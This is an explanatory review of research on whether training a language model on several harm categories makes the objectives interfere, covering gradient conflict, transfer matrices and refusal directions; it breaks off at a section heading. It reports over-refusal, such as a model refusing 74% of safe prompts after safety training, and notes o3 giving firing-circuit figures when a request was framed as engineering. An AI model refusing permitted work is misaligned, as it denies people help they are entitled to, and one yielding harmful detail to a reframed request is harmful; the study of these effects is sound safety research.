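# Do Safety Objectives for Different Harms Interfere Within One Trained Model?

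## What does it mean for safety objectives to interfere?

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on enormous amounts of it. Companies that build chat assistants on these models also train them to decline many kinds of requests, such as those for bomb recipes, phishing emails, abuse aimed at an ethnic group, or a stranger's home address. Usually one model learns to decline all of these through changes to the same parameters (the billions of numbers that determine what the model does). A *harm category* is a kind of harm that a safety policy treats as its own class, such as fraud or self-harm. A *safety objective* is the part of training that teaches the right behaviour for one category.

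Training a model harder on fraud might make it respond less well to people who talk about suicide. It might also help, or do nothing. *Interference* occurs when training or steering a model for one objective worsens its result on another. *Negative transfer* is an older machine learning term for nearly the same thing. It means that a model does worse on one task because it also trained on a different one. *Positive transfer* is the opposite. *Sharing to learn and learning to share* (2021), a review of multi-task methods, gives "destructive interference" as a synonym for negative transfer and traces the problem to contradictory requirements, which even related tasks can have.

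### How one model comes to carry many objectives

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of 333,963 labelled question-and-answer pairs, for example, divides harms into 14 categories: hate speech and offensive language; discrimination, stereotypes and injustice; violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement; financial crime, property crime and theft; privacy violation; drug abuse, weapons and banned substances; non-violent unethical behaviour; sexually explicit and adult content; controversial topics and politics; misinformation about ethics, laws and safety; terrorism and organised crime; self-harm; animal abuse; and child abuse.

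The categories overlap. One pair can carry several labels, and the labels for discrimination and hate speech have a correlation of 0.408. The categories also require different behaviour. Annotators were instructed to count an answer to a bigoted claim as safe only if it challenged the claim. Answers to political questions were supposed to cover both sides, and answers could not give out a person's private details, even to a relative. So a model that learned only to refuse would get some of these categories right and others wrong.

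*Refusal training* is fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples) that teaches a model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's safety training. Each safety-related prompt belongs to a category with its own written policy. The developers attach the policy to the prompt, have a reasoning model use it to produce an answer, and discard answers that a judge model finds unsafe. Then they remove the policy text and train on the prompt and the remaining answer. After training, the same parameters have to encode the policies for erotica, privacy and wrongdoing.

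In the older form of this training, the model learned to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues found the boundary between the two brittle. The refusal-trained model o3 gave full figures for an electrical firing circuit when the prompt read like an engineering exercise, but refused to give the same information when the prompt was blunter. Models can also make the opposite mistake of declining a harmless request, which is called *over-refusal*.

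Preference training uses comparisons between responses instead of model answers to copy. Ji and colleagues had annotators rank several responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. From the rankings they trained a reward model and a cost model, which score new responses, and then trained the chat model to earn high reward at low cost. That single cost covers all 14 harm categories, and the results depended on how the categories were combined. With a cost model built on rankings, the trained model beat its starting point on harmlessness in 82.57% of comparisons, against 64.50% when the cost was the highest output of 14 separate classifiers and 59.07% when it was their average. Ji and colleagues suspect that uneven correlations among the categories explain the difference, but the comparison can't confirm this because it gives one overall figure and no result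 per category.

Many systems add a *guard model*, a separate classifier that flags harmful prompts or responses. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes one version of Llama Guard, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to classify content under an industry-standard list of hazards. Although a guard model doesn't have to write tactful replies, it handles all the hazard categories with one set of parameters, so its objectives could also interfere with each other.

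Underneath, these procedures share the same machinery. A *loss* is a number that measures how far the model's output lies from the output its trainers wanted. The *gradient* of the loss lists, for every parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little, and a basic training step moves all the parameters slightly the other way. For several tasks at once, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, write the total as a weighted sum:

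$$L(\theta) = \sum_k w_k L_k(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the parameters, $L_k$ is the loss on task $k$, and $w_k is its weight. (In their networks each task also has a few parameters of its own; an ordinary language model has none.) If each task $k$ is a harm category, this is joint training on many safety objectives. The weights need not appear in the code. If a developer pools all the safety examples and averages the loss over them, a category with 2% of the examples gets a weight of 0.02, even if nobody chose that weight.

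### Gradients, representations and behaviour

Researchers can look for interference in a model's gradients, internal representations and behaviour. During training, they can check two objectives for *gradient conflict*, which means that their gradients have a negative dot product, so a small gradient step that helps one objective hurts the other. They can also check whether two harms share features in the model's internal representations, the patterns of activity that a request sets off. Finally, they can measure how the model behaves on each category of harm. This behaviour is what users encounter, and it can't safely be inferred from gradients or representations.

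Measuring how much tasks' gradients conflict is no substitute for measuring how well the model performs on each task. In *ForkMerge*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained an image classifier on a target task together with other tasks, and compared how closely the gradients agreed with how much the target task gained or lost in performance. The two were not strongly correlated, and the target task could lose more when the gradients agreed closely. They explain this by noting that an opposing gradient can keep a model from overfitting. Mueller and colleagues got a similar result on another image dataset, where more conflict accompanied less smooth training but had very little correlation with test accuracy. Their fish-recognition task did best when trained with the tasks that opposed it most. Training image classifiers is very different from refusal training, so these results don't show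 that conflict between harm categories is harmless.

A change in the parameters also doesn't have to damage a representation. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to distinguish harmful from harmless requests in eight safety-trained chat models. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to 138 versions of those models that had been trained further on ordinary data such as general instructions, code and maths problems. Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points in 84 versions. Internal activity also changed, but at the last token (word fragment) of the request the probes still separated harmful from harmless almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied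 with 91.7% of harmful requests.

The change appeared a few tokens later, at the last position before the answer begins, where the weakened models kept a median of 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests. A researcher who probed only the request would have found no damage, while one who probed only the later position might have concluded that the model could no longer tell the two kinds of request apart.

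The gap between representation and behaviour also appears for individual harm categories. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) reports that a simple readout could identify each of ten harm categories from a model's internal state. The readout's average score was already 0.903 at the model's first block, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Information readable that early may be little more than vocabulary, and the model may not use it when deciding whether to refuse.

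In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) isolated the part of a model's internal harm signal specific to each of 11 categories, then added it while the model processed harmless prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding the hate signal raised the share of harmless prompts that the model judged harmful by 60.6 points but made it refuse only 1.0% of the prompts. Adding the illegal activity signal raised harm judgments by only 5.1 points but made the model refuse 7.1%. The two effects were positively correlated across the 11 categories, so representations are informative overall, though they can mislead for a given category.

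Connecting the levels requires interventions. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the more internal components two tasks shared, the more training on one damaged the other. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance, which is much stronger evidence than the correlation alone that sharing caused the damage. The paper tested general tasks, not harm categories.

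### The transfer matrix

For behaviour, the cleanest summary is a *transfer matrix*. Each row is a category $i$ that the experimenter adds to training, and each column is a category $j$ to test. The entry compares a model trained on both with a model trained on $j$ alone:

$$T_{ij} = S_j(\text{trained on } i \text{ and } j) - S_j(\text{trained on } j \text{ alone})$$

$S_j$ is the share of test requests in category $j$ that the model handles as the policy requires. A negative entry is negative transfer. *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2018) argues for this kind of baseline, which compares the same algorithm with and without the other task's data, because otherwise the difference may come from the algorithm.

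Both runs should also use the same $j$ examples and the same amount of computation. But if half of every batch in the joint run belongs to $i$, the $j$ examples get fewer passes than in the $j$-only run. One remedy is to put neutral examples in the $j$-only run where the $i$ examples would be.

Here is an invented matrix, in percentage points. The last column gives the change in the share of harmless requests the model refuses, averaged over the row's two joint models, so a positive number in that column is bad.

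| Category added | Self-harm | Fraud | Weapons | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | – | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| Fraud | **−9** | – | +3 | +2 |
| Weapons | +1 | +4 | – | +11 |

The harmful entry is −9. Adding fraud examples made the model worse at handling self-harm, perhaps because they teach flat refusals, while the self-harm policy calls for a supportive reply. The effect of self-harm examples on fraud is +2. There is no reason to expect the two effects to be equal, and *Donors and Recipients* (2025) reports asymmetric transfer for ordinary tasks and languages.

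Over-refusal needs its own column because the weapons row shows a problem only there. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a real example, in a model trained to refuse prompts that ask for political manipulation. After training, the model's average rate of unsafe answers on three broader safety benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, but its refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%. Much of the apparent positive transfer may just come from the model refusing far more prompts, whether or not they are harmful.

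Published experiments often use a different baseline, the model before any training on category $i$. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, come close to filling two rows of such a matrix. They trained some versions of one model only on safety examples about harassment and others only on safety examples about illegal acts, with equal sample counts. Both kinds became safer on categories missing from their training data. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) contains a full 12-by-12 grid, but for the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training rather than for refusal.

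These designs measure carry-over, which is how much training on one harm improves a model's handling of another. Carry-over and interference can occur together. Suppose a model handles 20% of self-harm requests correctly before any safety training, 50% after fraud training alone, 90% after self-harm training alone, and 81% after training on both together. Fraud training alone raised the self-harm score by 30 points, but adding it to self-harm training lowered the score by 9 points.

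A single negative entry is weak evidence of interference. Cao and colleagues repeated each fine-tune with three random seeds, and harmful compliance differed between seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so the −9 could be due to chance. It could also depend on the weights in the sum. Jiang and colleagues call negative transfer weak if it occurs at a particular weight, and strong if it occurs at every positive weight for the added task. Filling in the matrix once for the 14 BeaverTails categories requires training 91 joint models and 14 single-category models, before any repeats over seeds or weights.

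### Which conflict did a study measure?

The first three columns of the matrix measure whether better behaviour on one harm, such as fraud, comes with worse behaviour on another, such as self-harm. The over-refusal column measures the conflict between safety and usefulness, which far more of the literature addresses. The experiments of Cao and colleagues belong in that column because they examine the conflict between training on ordinary tasks and refusal in general. The work of Yuan and colleagues also belongs there because its reward multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, so an unsafe answer receives no reward and a useless one receives little. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) belongs there too, because although it analyses the gradients of harmful data, it relates them to harmless requests rather than to a second harm.

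The matrix doesn't compare safety with fairness or privacy. Fairness concerns whether errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. A guard model that catches every slur but wrongly flags posts in one dialect twice as often as in another does well on hate and badly on fairness. *FairBranch* (2023) likewise separates the transfer of bias between tasks from negative transfer, which it measures as accuracy lost relative to a single-task model. The word "privacy" causes confusion because it can refer to a harm category or a property of training. The harm category covers requests to find or expose somebody's personal data, while the training property is whether the model reveals its training data. A model could refuse every request for a home address and still leak its training data.

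### Other reasons a category can be weak

If a model handles 13 harm categories well and the fourteenth badly, interference is only one possible cause. The category may have too little data. Ji and colleagues name child abuse and animal abuse as underrepresented in BeaverTails. The labels may also be noisy. BeaverTails annotators agreed on whether a question-answer pair was safe 81.68% of the time, and on which of two answers was less harmful only 60.91% of the time.

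Or the policy itself may be unclear, and no training method can recover a boundary that nobody has defined. In the project's first two weeks, the researchers and annotators disagreed so much about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question that a large part of the rankings became unusable. *STAR-1* (2025), a safety dataset with eight categories, leaves out borderline cases such as political topics that countries treat differently. López-Ávila and colleagues point out that a civics tutor and a public-sector assistant may need different limits on the same topic.

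The best check on all of these is a model trained on the weak category alone. If that model is just as weak on the category, the other 13 categories did not cause the weakness. If it is clearly stronger, they probably did. The effect also depends on the amount of data, as Wang and colleagues explain. A category with few examples has a poor baseline and is likely to gain from training alongside other categories, whereas even a slightly different category can hurt one with plenty of examples. An entry measured with a hundred examples per category could therefore change sign with ten thousand.

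## When does training on many tasks at once do damage?

Whether tasks help or hurt each other in joint training depends on several conditions, including the amount of data. Researchers have studied these conditions mostly with images, simulated robots and human languages. Their experiments measure conflicts between ordinary tasks, not between harm categories, so they provide only indirect evidence about safety training.

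### What one training step does to another task

A training step moves the parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta g$. Here $g$ is usually the gradient of the combined loss and $\eta$ is the step size, a small positive number. To estimate what the step does to the loss on task $j$, multiply the slope of $L_j$ in each parameter by the distance that parameter moves, then add up the results:

$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta \, g_j \cdot g$$

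Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Recon*, derive this from a Taylor expansion for the case where $g$ is the gradient of one other task, $g_i$. It explains why a negative dot product counts as gradient conflict. To compare directions without regard to length, researchers use the *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos\phi_{ij} = \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\| \, \|g_j\|}$$

It is 1 when two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 when they are opposite.

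Suppose a model has only two parameters, and task 1's gradient is $g_1 = (1, 0)$. The table shows what happens when training follows the average of $g_1$ and task 2's gradient $g_2$, for two versions of $g_2$ that differ only in length.

| $g_2$ | Cosine | Average gradient | Change in loss 1 | Change in loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | (0.2, 0.4) | −0.2η | −0.2η |
| (−1.8, 2.4) | −0.6 | (−0.4, 1.2) | **+0.4η** | −3.6η |

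When the two gradients are equally long, both tasks improve even though the gradients conflict. When $g_2$ is three times as long as $g_1$, task 1 gets worse. The optimiser is still working as intended, because the sum of the two losses falls by 3.2η.

The literature uses two definitions of conflict, which give different results in the equal-length case. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two tasks as conflicting when the cosine between their gradients is negative, which is true in both rows. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) defines a task as conflicting when its gradient has a negative dot product with the overall gradient, which is true only when $g_2$ is tripled. A task that opposes the overall gradient must also oppose at least one other task, but the reverse doesn't always hold. One paper could therefore report frequent conflict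 and another report none for the same training run.

The number of tasks also matters. Suppose $K$ tasks have gradients of length 1, and one task's gradient has a cosine of $-c$ with each of the others. Its dot product with the sum of all the gradients is $1 - (K-1)c$. If this is negative, training on all the tasks at once can hurt that task. It can't be negative with two tasks, but with 14, the number of categories in BeaverTails, it is negative once $c$ exceeds 1/13, or about 0.08.

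### Opposed directions, unequal lengths and high curvature

Conflict isn't harmful on its own, according to Yu and colleagues, because the average gradient is still the right direction for lowering the average loss. They expect damage when three conditions coincide: the gradients point in opposing directions, their lengths are very different, and the loss is highly curved. They measure how similar the lengths are with

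$$\Phi(g_i, g_j) = \frac{2\|g_i\|\|g_j\|}{\|g_i\|^2 + \|g_j\|^2}$$

which is 1 for equal lengths and approaches 0 as the lengths diverge. In the table it is 1 for the equal-length pair and 0.6 after the tripling.

Curvature is how quickly the slope changes as the parameters move. The first-order formula assumes that the slope stays constant for the whole step. A better estimate adds a second term:

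$$\Delta L_j \approx -\eta \, g_j \cdot g + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 \, g^\top H_j \, g$$

Here $H_j$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $L_j$. If loss 1 in the earlier equal-length pair has a curvature of 100 along the average gradient, it changes by $-0.2\eta + 10\eta^2$. A step size of 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.001, but a step size of 0.03 raises it by 0.003. So high curvature can make a step that looks good for both tasks harmful. When one gradient dominates, high curvature also makes the gain on the dominant task look too large and the harm to the other look too small.

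There is little direct evidence that this combination matters, and the evidence from training a network covers only two simulated robot tasks, too few to establish a general cause. Yu and colleagues first built a two-parameter problem with steep, curved valleys, where Adam, a widely used optimiser, stalled at a point where all three conditions held. They then examined the first 100 iterations of training a network to make a simulated robot arm do two tasks, reaching and pressing a button. Curvature stayed positive and grew. When the gradients conflicted, the conflict was usually strong relative to their difference in length, though this became less common once training started to succeed on both tasks.

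Gradient lengths can differ greatly between tasks in language models. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, trained three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of giving it answers to copy. Although they sampled every task equally often, programming problems produced squared gradient lengths up to 15 times those of a set of maths problems. In a second mixture, simple arithmetic reached 33 times the squared length of harder maths, which makes the gradient about 5.7 times as long. At that ratio, a cosine of −0.18 between two tasks' gradients would be enough for a step along their average to hurt the task with the shorter gradient.

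The long gradients did not come from the tasks with the most left to learn, where they might be acceptable. Programming had some of the smallest gains in reward, and arithmetic had the smallest of its group in the second half of training. When Wu and colleagues sampled long-gradient tasks more often, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 61.97% to 60.48% on the mixed tasks and from 69.67% to 66.00% on the maths tasks, but the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gained slightly on maths, from 63.33% to 64.20%. Wu and colleagues could not explain the imbalance by rewards or by the length of prompts and answers, and they don't know whether it also occurs in supervised fine-tuning, the method that much refusal training uses.

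### When the network is too small

Joint training also makes tasks share a limited number of parameters. Shi and colleagues compared joint and separate training on images that combine a handwritten digit with an item of clothing. Separate networks reached 98.37% and 89.63% accuracy on the two tasks, compared with 97.42% and 88.82% for a joint network. But the two separate networks together were twice the size of the joint one, so part of the gap may reflect lost capacity instead of conflicting goals. Damage also doesn't simply grow with the number of tasks. On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 attributes to recognise, the joint network did slightly better, with an average error of 8.33%, compared with 8.38% for 40 separate networks that took up 39 times as much memory.

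Joint training can do much more damage. In robot experiments by Yu and colleagues, a network trained jointly in the ordinary way learned fewer than half of ten manipulation tasks, while separately trained networks eventually learned them all.

Translation offers a cleaner test of capacity. Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, trained networks of 11, 44, 176 and 704 million parameters on English paired with up to 15 other languages. For each language pair they compared the test loss of a network trained on that pair alone with the loss of a joint network:

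$$I = \frac{L_{\text{alone}} - L_{\text{joint}}}{L_{\text{alone}}}$$

A value of −0.05 means joint training raised the loss by 5%. When 15.2 million English–Spanish sentence pairs made up a fifth of the training data, joint training hurt Spanish badly in the two smallest networks, made no difference at 176 million parameters and helped at 704 million.

The ratio of parameters to data seems to matter more than either number alone. The 176-million-parameter network with 15.2 million Spanish pairs behaved much like the 44-million-parameter network with 3.8 million. Adding data in other languages made interference worse in the small networks, but large ones could benefit from it. When 3.8 million Spanish pairs made up only about 3% of the data, the largest network's loss was more than 10% lower than when it was trained on Spanish alone.

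Shaham and colleagues also found that language similarity and the number of languages had little effect on interference when Spanish data were plentiful. With the full Spanish dataset, it made little difference whether French or Chinese was added, although French is much more similar to Spanish. Similarity helped somewhat when Spanish had only 118,000 sentence pairs. Dividing a fixed amount of other-language data among 14 languages instead of one helped slightly when Spanish data were scarce and made little difference otherwise. If safety training behaves the same way, dividing a policy into more categories needn't cause interference, provided that each category keeps its share of the data.

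### How much of each task to train on

Developers control that share. Many multilingual projects set it with a *sampling temperature* $T$, drawing examples of task $k$ with probability proportional to $(D_k / \sum_i D_i)^{1/T}$, where $D_k$ is the task's number of examples. At $T = 1$ each task appears in proportion to its data, and higher temperatures give small tasks a larger share. The table shows how temperature affected translation from English into Czech (51.8 million sentence pairs) and Gujarati (156,000) in experiments by Shaham and colleagues. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, and higher is better.

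| Parameters | Target language | Trained alone | Joint, $T = 1$ | Joint, $T = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 million | Czech | 19.6 | 16.7 | 14.5 |
| 11 million | Gujarati | 1.6 | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| 704 million | Czech | 22.9 | 23.4 | 21.9 |
| 704 million | Gujarati | 1.3 | 10.3 | 13.0 |

In the small network, Czech got worse as Gujarati improved. In the large network, joint training at $T = 1$ beat separate training for both languages, and Czech fell below its separately trained score only at temperatures of 4 and 5. Earlier work usually used a temperature of 5, so Shaham and colleagues suspect that some reports of severe interference came from badly chosen settings. A safety developer who copies the examples of a rare harm category many times is making the same kind of choice, and could worsen the model's performance on common categories.

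Later work on *pretraining*, the initial training on raw text, also finds that larger models suffer less. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. They fitted the loss on one language to a formula with $K$ languages, $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of text in that language:

$$L = L_{\min} + a \, K^{\phi} N^{-\alpha} + b \, K^{\psi} D^{-\beta}$$

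The other symbols are constants they estimated from the runs. They found $\phi = 0.11$, so each added language uses up a little capacity, and $\psi = -0.04$, so each added language slightly reduces the text that the others need. To support four times as many languages without making any of them worse, a developer would need 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total text, which is 32% less text per language. This interference is mild, but the runs measured how well a model predicts text, not how it handles refusals.

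Averages can hide large differences between pairs, so Longpre and colleagues also built a transfer matrix for 38 languages at 2 billion parameters. They compared a model trained only on the target language with one trained half on the target and half on another language. A pair scored zero if the mixed model needed exactly twice as much text to reach the same loss, which meant the second language had neither helped nor hurt. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest. The average score was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't. Similarity mattered more here than in the translation experiments.

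How much language A helped B also had almost no correlation with how much B helped A ($r = -0.11$). The first-order formula can't explain this, because it predicts that a step of size $\eta$ along either task's own gradient has the same effect on the other task, $-\eta \, g_i \cdot g_j$. Any asymmetry has to come from unequal gradient lengths, curvature, or changes that build up over many steps. A developer therefore can't predict which of two objectives will suffer from the dot product alone.

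### Gradients in larger language models

If tasks interfere less with each other in large language models, their gradients might also conflict less. Li and colleagues measured gradient conflict in two models they trained from scratch. One had a billion parameters and trained on web text in English, Hindi, German, Chinese, French and Arabic. The other had 750 million parameters and trained on English text from six sources: web pages, Wikipedia, conversations, forums, books and news. Training lasted 120,000 steps, with 256 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch.

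Li and colleagues formally define conflict using the overall gradient, but they measured cosines between the gradients of pairs of tasks. These cosines started high and fell during training. They were higher between related languages, such as English and German, than between distant ones, but seldom dropped below −0.1 for any pair of languages. Cosines between the English sources stayed mostly positive. Li and colleagues conclude that tasks in large-scale language-model training are usually aligned or close to orthogonal. In a smaller English–Hindi model, an algorithm that removes conflict between gradients performed about as well as ordinary mixing, as expected if there was little conflict to remove.

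Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, still rose when languages were mixed. For English it was 9.30 in a billion-parameter model trained on English alone, 10.60 when Hindi was added and 11.13 when German was added too. Every run had the same number of steps and the same batch size, so English's share of the data fell from all to half and then a third. The rise in perplexity could come entirely from seeing less English. The comparison by Longpre and colleagues avoids this problem by allowing the mixed model twice as much text.

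For the English sources, the mixed model showed negative transfer in predicting text but positive transfer in answering questions. Its average perplexity was 12.77, compared with 11.10 for six separate models, each tested on its own source. But it answered 46.4% of the questions correctly across four reasoning and common-sense tests, compared with 43.6% for the best separate model.

If gradients rarely conflict, it may be more useful to ask how often to sample each task. The paper's method, PiKE, estimates the size and noise of each task's gradient every 1,000 steps, then samples more from tasks whose gradients are large and not very noisy. With English and Hindi, average accuracy on a four-choice test rose from 27.3% under equal mixing to 30.0%, though guessing would score 25%. With German added, English perplexity improved from 11.13 to 9.49, while German worsened from 9.29 to 13.87. A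 variant that favours tasks with high losses avoided most of this damage, and at one setting its average perplexity was 8.18, against 8.29 for equal mixing. So performance on an objective can suffer because it is sampled too rarely, even when its gradient doesn't conflict with any other.

PiKE is in some tension with the reinforcement-learning results, where sampling more from tasks with large gradients usually lowered the average. But PiKE also takes noise into account and applies to a different stage of training, and the published experiments can't show which difference matters.

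### From pretraining to safety training

The measurements by Li and colleagues are good evidence that objectives in a large model need not conflict, but they are much weaker evidence about refusal training. In pretraining, every task has the same goal, predicting the next token, and the texts share a lot of grammar and knowledge. Safety objectives may require different replies to requests that look alike. The cosines had also fallen by the end of pretraining, which is when fine-tuning begins.

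Whether a cosine of −0.1 does damage also depends on the number of tasks. If six tasks have gradients of equal length, a task with a cosine of −0.1 with all the others still gains from a step based on the average gradient, because $1 - 5 \times 0.1$ is positive. With 14 tasks it loses, because $1 - 13 \times 0.1$ is negative. Similarly, the guarantee that Li and colleagues prove for the combined loss holds under equal sampling of $K$ tasks if every cosine is above $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.2 for six tasks but about −0.08 for 14. Noise could also hide some of the conflict between tasks. Random errors in a gradient estimated from a small batch make it longer but don't, on average, change its dot product with another gradient, so they push measured cosines towards zero.

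Fine-tuning seems to produce more conflict, at least in some models. Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, fine-tuned models on 1,630 conversations and reasoning problems translated into eight languages. In Llama-3-8B, the cosines between gradients for different languages often turned negative and varied widely. In Qwen3-8B, which was already better at these languages, they stayed mostly positive, with occasional sharp conflicts. Because the examples were translations of one another, the conflict in Llama can't have come from training the model to give different answers in different languages. The amount of conflict depended on the starting model, so a result for one chat model may not hold for another.

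The conflicts were also concentrated in certain layers, often the early or late ones. A dot product over the whole model is the sum of the dot products of its layers, so agreement in most layers can hide strong opposition in a few. However, Hoang and colleagues counted a layer as conflicted at a given step if even one of the 28 language pairs had a negative cosine, which is an easy condition to meet.

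More conflict was not associated with worse results. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3-8B's average score on the training languages from 38.8 to 44.0, while Qwen3-8B's fell from 68.4 to 67.6 despite having less conflict. Because these figures compare each model with itself before fine-tuning, they don't separate interference between languages from ordinary forgetting. Updates designed to reduce conflict scored 1.6 to 2.9 points higher than plain fine-tuning across four models, but only 0.8 to 1.8 points higher than fine-tuning with a balanced number of examples per language. Balancing the data alone therefore gave some of the apparent benefit of resolving conflict.

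Capacity is probably less of a problem for safety training than it was for the small translation networks. The 44-million-parameter network with severe interference had less than one parameter for each of its 75 million training sentence pairs. An 8-billion-parameter chat model fine-tuned on all of BeaverTails would have about 24,000 parameters for each example. This comparison overstates the chat model's available capacity, because its parameters also have to preserve what it learned before, and developers often train only a small set of added weights.

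Damage is more likely to come from differences in what the policies require. Fraud and weapons policies mostly require similar refusals, so their gradients may largely agree. A self-harm policy that requires a supportive reply could produce gradients that conflict with both, especially if most of the training examples are about fraud and weapons. This is a prediction from the first-order formula, and testing it would require measuring gradients separately for each harm category during refusal training.

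## Do models represent different harms in the same way?

If a model represents fraud and weapons almost identically, training it to refuse one should also affect how it treats the other. Several groups have tested for this overlap by comparing models' internal activity on prompts about different harms. They mostly studied models that had already been trained, so their results are only indirect evidence about interference.

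### How to compute a direction for a harm

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer the token has an *activation*, a list of several thousand numbers. To find a direction for fraud, researchers run fraudulent and harmless requests through the model, average the activations of each group at one layer and one token, and subtract:

$$v_c = \frac{1}{|H_c|}\sum_{p \in H_c} x(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{|B_c|}\sum_{p \in B_c} x(p)$$

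Here $x(p)$ is the activation for prompt $p$, and $H_c$ and $B_c$ are the harmful and harmless prompts for category $c$. The cosine between two such directions measures their similarity, as it does for gradients.

The choice of harmless prompts matters a lot. Park and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar topic and form, so the subtraction cancels most of what the two prompts have in common. For example, they matched a request for a plan to grow illegal cannabis in a hidden indoor operation with the same request about heirloom tomatoes. They built 100 pairs for each of 11 categories and kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one.

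Without matching, directions can look alike for the wrong reason. Suppose the harmful prompts in every category differ from one common set of harmless prompts by the same vector $s$, and each category adds a part $u_c$ of its own, at right angles to $s$ and to the other categories' parts. If these parts all have the same length $\|u\|$, the cosine between any two directions is

$$\frac{\|s\|^2}{\|s\|^2 + \|u\|^2}$$

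which is 0.8 when $s$ is twice as long as $u$. The shared vector may reflect a general sense of harm, but it also picks up accidents such as sentence length or the style of a dataset.

The results also depend on which token's activations are measured. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, found that activations at the last token of a request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last token before the answer clustered by whether the model would refuse. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

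Zhao and colleagues tested the difference with *steering*, which adds a direction to a model's activations to see how its behaviour changes. They asked models whether a harmless request, such as one about making a cake, could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". *HARC* (2026) reports that the cosine similarity between the two directions also varies with depth in Llama-3.1-8B, peaking around layer 12 and falling in the late layers.

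Representing two harms in the same way can therefore mean that a model recognises them alike or that it refuses them alike. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions varied more between risk categories than refusal directions did.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one direction in each chat model that, when added, made the model refuse harmless instructions. This early result suggested that all refusals were alike, but the study treated harmful requests as a single class, so it could not show whether categories differ. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, later found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction strengthens refusal. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*,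 also concluded that several directions jointly control safety behaviour.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (February 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. Some concern harm, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others are unrelated to harm and apply when the request is incomplete, asks for something the model can't do, or treats the model as a person. For each kind, they computed a direction from the model's activations at the token just before the answer, using 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones. In Gemma-2-9B, cosines between directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to orthogonal.

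Those figures overstate how much harms differ from one another. Most of the low values come from comparing a harm with something else, such as an incomplete request. The cosines among the four directions built from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse, are much higher:

| | Crimes | Inappropriate topics | Unqualified advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
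| Crimes | – | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Inappropriate topics | – | – | 0.73 |

The remaining differences aren't sampling noise, because fresh samples of prompts from the same category gave directions with average cosines of 0.98 to 0.99.

Even the high values may be somewhat inflated by differences between datasets, because most of the directions share one pool of harmless prompts, from a dataset called WildGuardMix. One direction also takes its harmful prompts from WildGuardMix, so these differences can't affect it. It covers harm in general and should resemble all four SORRY-Bench directions, but its cosines with them are only 0.51 to 0.73.

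Joad and colleagues also tested whether the directions reflect the reason for refusing or just the topic. They rewrote prompts to keep the topic but invite a different kind of refusal, rebuilt the directions from the new prompts, and steered Gemma with them. One rewrite raised the number of refusals that cited the model's own limitations from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three others shifted the stated reason by only four to seven responses, and two had no measurable effect. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that the directions at least partly reflect the reason for refusing.

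### One control, several wordings

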